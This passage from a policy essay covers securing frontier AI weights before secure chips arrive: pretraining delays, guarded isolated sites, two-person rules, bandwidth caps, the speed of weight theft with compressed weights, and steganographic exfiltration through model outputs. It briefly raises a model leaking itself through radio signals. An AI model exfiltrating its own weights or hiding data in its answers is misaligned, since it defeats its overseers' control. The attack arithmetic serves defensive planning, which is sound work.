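Companies have announced much smaller steps. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The main reasons were the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company could extend the delay if its progress is unsatisfactory (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

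Pausing pretraining for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because other research would continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a modelled delay of two to three days, which he considers slightly too low. Waiting periods, which bar the use of a new model for AI research until some time after its completion, cause longer delays. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period. In Lifland's model, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the superhuman researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

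None of these delays would change the table's first row unless the capability was due in the last weeks of 2028 and the sealed enclosure arrived exactly on time. A slowdown would have to last years to give secure accelerators time to arrive.

If the United States alone delayed for that long, China could catch up. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year unilateral pause would erase the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and argues for a slower pace instead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is possible only with an international agreement. He wants companies to pause their AI research as soon as possible and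 governments to use that time to negotiate.

Weak security undermines either plan. Harjas argues that a lead is worthless if a rival can steal it, and Christiano worries that a laboratory that held back a powerful model for safety reasons would lose it to thieves in the meantime. The risk of theft depends on whether the delay comes before or after training. A laboratory that postpones training has no new weights to steal, but if it trains the model and then waits 90 days, a thief could steal the weights and use them immediately while the laboratory's own researchers still can't. Until secure accelerators exist, a delay before training is therefore safer than an equally long delay after it, even though waiting periods after training do more to slow AI research.

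## Protecting weights before such chips exist

A laboratory can make its weights much harder to steal without waiting for new accelerators. Guards, an isolated network and a slow link to the outside would stop most attacks if the laboratory runs its best model only for its own staff, at one or two sites it controls. Much of this could be working by mid-2028, before any secure chip is ready. These measures give far less protection to a model that serves millions of customers or runs in someone else's building.

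The draft SL5 standard calls for secure sites as well as secure chips, but the site measures work with any accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues say these measures take years of planning but give no lead times for individual measures, so most of the lead times used here are assumptions.

### Isolated networks and guarded buildings

The draft starts with a network with no connection to the outside world. Staff may use it from several guarded sites joined by encrypted lines, and the weight enclaves sit inside it under even stricter rules. An outside hacker then has no direct route in and must work through the data that a laboratory imports for training and research. The draft requires staff to hold this data in a separate area until it passes screening, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect data designed to subvert an AI model.

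Isolation slows research because nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Every program must pass tests and be signed before it runs there, although experiments outside the enclaves face fewer rules. Isolation restricts customers more, since the draft allows no publicly accessible systems on this network. A laboratory that followed the draft would have to serve the public with a different, less sensitive model.

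The rooms have unbroken walls, interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes wherever protected material is not locked away, which presumably includes a running accelerator. An attacker can't open a chip package and probe its memory in five minutes. They would have to carry the chip away, and its memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Guards and an automatic power cut can therefore partly replace tamper response. But the chip's identity key would survive, so the laboratory would have to remove a missing chip from its key server's list immediately.

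None of this helps if an armed force or a hostile government seizes the site and keeps the machines running. A remote switch that cuts the power might help if somebody used it in time.

The draft also calls for shielded racks, which weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their original power. The racks stop an eavesdropper who has got past the building's own shielding. They might also stop an AI model that varied its computations to send signals by radio, a possibility Thiergart and colleagues take seriously. But someone who opens the rack can still attach a probe. The draft leaves open whether laboratories need the full 100 decibels. Less shielding would make the racks easier to cool and repair.

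The draft relies on a two-person rule to guard against insiders. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present in the protected area at all times, and anyone else needs an escort. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights, for example by each holding part of a key.

The benefit depends on how easily a foreign service can recruit staff. Suppose a site has ten such custodians, and the service has a 5% chance of turning each one. It then has a 40% chance of turning at least one, but only a 9% chance of turning at least two. Those figures assume the recruitments are independent. A good recruiter would look for two friends who work the same shift, which would raise the chance of turning two. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough for SL5, and think laboratories may need government help.

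The rule also makes repairs labor-intensive. If a laboratory used 35,000 accelerators internally and 5% failed each year, two cleared people would have to handle about five failures a day.

### A physical limit on outgoing data

The most unusual measure in the draft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Weights are far larger than the text a model produces, so a slow link can transmit useful answers but would take a very long time to transmit the weights.

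A 2-terabyte weight file contains 16 trillion bits. Over a link capped at 1 megabit per second, it takes

16 trillion ÷ 1 million = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

This holds even if nobody notices the theft, and whether it is carried out by a hacker, through a backdoored chip or by the model itself. An insider could still carry the weights out, since 2 terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive.

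The cap has to apply to the whole enclave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own 1-megabit link, the attacker could copy all the weights in 27 minutes. An attacker who had got into two enclaves holding the same model would need half of the 185 days.

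Compression is a bigger problem. A company that compresses a model to run it cheaply needs the smaller version to work immediately, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compressing it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and then retraining it on about 0.01% as much text as its makers had used. The model's score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

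Brown and colleagues conclude that thieves could compress models 16 to 100 times with little loss. The lower figure is plausible, although a 7-billion-parameter model that had much less retraining did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits. The upper figure is based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, without a full test of the repaired model, so it makes sense to treat it as a worst case.

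Brown and colleagues also assume a fixed chance each day that the theft is detected. If that chance is *p* and the theft takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table uses a *p* of 1%, and its last column uses their figure of ten pages of text per user per day, or 240,000 bits.

| Compression | Time at 1 megabit per second | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Cap that restores 185 days | Text users served at that cap |
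|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 185 days | 16% | 1 megabit per second | 360,000 |
| 4-fold | 46 days | 63% | 250 kilobits per second | 90,000 |
| 16-fold | 12 days | 89% | 63 kilobits per second | 22,500 |
| 100-fold | 1.9 days | 98% | 10 kilobits per second | 3,600 |

A laboratory that stores its model at 4 bits per parameter has already done some of the possible compression. Going from 4 bits to 1.15 would cut the 185 days to 53.

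Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, which is reasonable because a model uses all its layers to produce every answer. But if a thief could retrain the rest of the model after stealing 60% of the weights, stealing that share uncompressed would take 111 days.

The laboratory could try to make the pieces incompatible by regularly transforming the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can largely undo this for a single layer with standard matrix methods, but that rebuilding a whole model was much harder, so the transformations might still delay an attacker.

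A tight cap looks tolerable for internal research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing most of the processing inside the enclave and sending out only the results, without the model's long chains of reasoning. The protected model could also plan an experiment and have a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out. The 10-kilobit cap would let 3,600 people each read ten pages a day, but thousands of AI agents writing code would soon reach it.

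### Serving customers through a narrow link

Serving a model to the public requires much more bandwidth. Sending ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million people takes about 280 megabits per second, and a thief who controlled a link that fast could send out the 2-terabyte file of weights in 16 hours.

If the laboratory inspects its traffic, the thief has to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. Extracting the weights as text would then take about nine years. If each account also received one image a day, it would take 65 days, and 16-fold compression would cut that to four days. A laboratory worried about theft should therefore probably generate images on separate machines that don't hold its most valuable weights.

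Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose checking a model's answers for hidden data. Language models pick each word partly at random, but a computer can reproduce the choice if it knows the number that started the random sequence. A separate, isolated server repeats the calculation and flags words the model would almost never have chosen. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, this limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

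That is a large gain with little effect on customers, but 16-fold compression would bring the 200 days back below two weeks. The checking server also needs a copy of the weights, so the laboratory has one more machine to protect.

Another option is to shrink the answers so that a tighter cap does less harm. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely, then compressed the result to about 3% of the original size. At that ratio, a 1-megabit link could serve 12 million text users instead of 360,000. The rewriting would annoy customers who need exact code or long documents.

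Their more extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the protected site drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, which the large model answers. On school mathematics problems that only larger models had solved, the small model corrected 23% of its failures this way. But it corrected 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from the extra reasoning. On a harder mathematics competition, the large model's answers didn't help at all, so ten bits can't yet replace access to the large model.

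### Two stopgaps for existing accelerators

The first stopgap is to run only the fused, pre-checked programs described in the draft standard. A laboratory can do this without the chip maker's involvement. It works well for serving a finished model, because serving repeats the same calculations for every token. It is less suited to research, where each change to a program would need a new check.

The method also requires a check that blocks every unapproved program. On Blackwell, this check relies on the host's processor, so an attacker who compromised the processor could presumably load an unapproved program. The stopgap makes a software attack harder but leaves the weakness that the new chips should fix.

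The second stopgap is to put tamper-evident enclosures around racks already in service. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that such retrofits need extra supply-chain security because they are installed after the chip leaves the factory, and that they may be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator. A seal is more useful in a guarded building than on its own, especially if breaking it sets off the alarm and cuts the rack's power. It would also expose a technician who secretly added a listening device during a repair.

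The table gives lead times from the start of work. The figures for buildings are based on ordinary data centres, which have taken about 15 months to three years. The figure for enclosures comes from Petrie and Aarne, and the rest are guesses.

| Measure | Main attack it covers | What it leaves open | Lead time | Cost to research or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Hacking from the internet | Insiders, poisoned data, backdoored equipment | 12 to 18 months | Slower coding, no public service |
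| Guarded, shielded building | Break-ins, eavesdropping from outside | Cleared insiders, backdoored equipment, seizure by force | 12 to 18 months to convert a hall, 2 to 3 years to build | Staff must work on site |
| Shielded racks | Eavesdropping from inside the building | Anyone who opens a rack, backdoored equipment, seizure | About 12 months | Little for research, slower repairs |
| Two-person access | A single bribed employee | Two who cooperate, backdoored equipment, seizure | 6 to 12 months, mostly vetting | Delays for repairs and approvals |
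| Cap on outgoing data | Any theft over the network, including by a backdoored chip | Drives carried out by insiders, seizure | 3 to 6 months | Severe for public service, moderate for research |
| Pre-checked programs | Misuse of approved code | Flaws in the host's processor, backdoored chips, insiders who sign code, seizure | 6 to 12 months for serving, unknown for training | Slow changes to code |
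| Tamper-evident enclosures | Secret changes to machines | Chips altered before sealing, authorised insiders, open theft, seizure | 1 to 3 years | More downtime for repairs |

A laboratory that started in January 2027 could have all of these measures in place by mid-2028, except a new building and perhaps the enclosures. If a dangerous model arrives that early, these measures will be the only physical protection available.

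### Whether a strong building can replace a strong chip

The argument for relying on the building is that guards can keep a physical attacker from reaching the chip, and the cap on outgoing data can keep a software attacker from getting the weights out even if every computer inside has a flaw. An ordinary accelerator might then be good enough.

Nevo's plan for a national programme is based partly on this argument. He wants the government to fund small pilot sites that can run a finished model but not train one from scratch. They would test security technology, and could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after training. But he also writes that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, so facilities that could do both, like the chips, don't exist yet.

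The argument gets weaker as the number of sites grows. If each site had a 2% chance of a successful break-in each year, a single site would have a good chance of lasting until the new chips arrived. With 20 sites, the chance of at least one break-in would be 33% a year. The chips would protect every site equally, but one flaw in their design could expose all of them.

The rented hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use is even harder to protect, because the guards and technicians work for the company that rents it out. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warns that a Chinese company doesn't need to hack Silicon Valley when it can rent the server next door. A laboratory could rent a whole building and choose the guards, but a cloud company is unlikely to accept that at every site that serves the public. Chips that protect themselves from the building's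 owner would help most at those sites.

Both sides are right, but about different models. A well-secured building could probably provide most of a secure chip's protection if the laboratory keeps the model inside it, accepts a low-bandwidth connection and has only one or two such sites. It can't do this for a model served from dozens of rented data centres. Fortunately, the model that most worries the SL5 Task Force, an automated AI researcher, is also the one a laboratory has the best reason to keep to itself, although competition could still push the laboratory to sell access.

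### What to start in 2027

Companies can't do all of this alone, and the US government has begun to accept some responsibility. It issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026 and a national security memorandum on 6 June (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Six weeks later, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

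Others want the government to go further. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, covers a report's proposal to put the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of protecting models and data centres, and to open federal services to the industry. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in November that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. That principle matters most if the chips come late, because a company might pay for two years of guards and narrow links but would struggle to justify seven years of them while its competitors did without.

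Nobody will know in 2027 which hardware date is right, but some work makes sense under all of them. A laboratory should install the cap on outgoing data, start vetting custodians and design a protected building. Chip makers and their customers should write the missing tamper specification, and the government should help with vetting. The table lists the additional work each party would have to start under each of the three hardware dates from the earlier comparison.

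| Who | Early: sealed enclosure in early 2029 | Middle: new chip in early 2031 | Late: new chip in early 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Order sealed racks and convert one hall to hold them | Begin a purpose-built site to open by 2030, and turn its serving code into pre-checked programs | Begin two purpose-built sites, and plan to keep the most dangerous models off rented hardware until 2034 |
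| Chip maker | Give the enclosure's builders full details of power, cooling and firmware, and samples to test | Assign designers to memory isolation and tamper response for the 2030 or 2031 generation | Develop firmware that restricts the order of programs on existing chips, and keep a small team on the secure design |
| Government | Release anti-tamper techniques before the enclosure's design closes in mid-2028, and assign a team to attack prototypes | Fund a feasibility study and an inference-only pilot site, and promise to buy the first secure chips | Seek money for the full-scale secure data centres that Nevo proposes |
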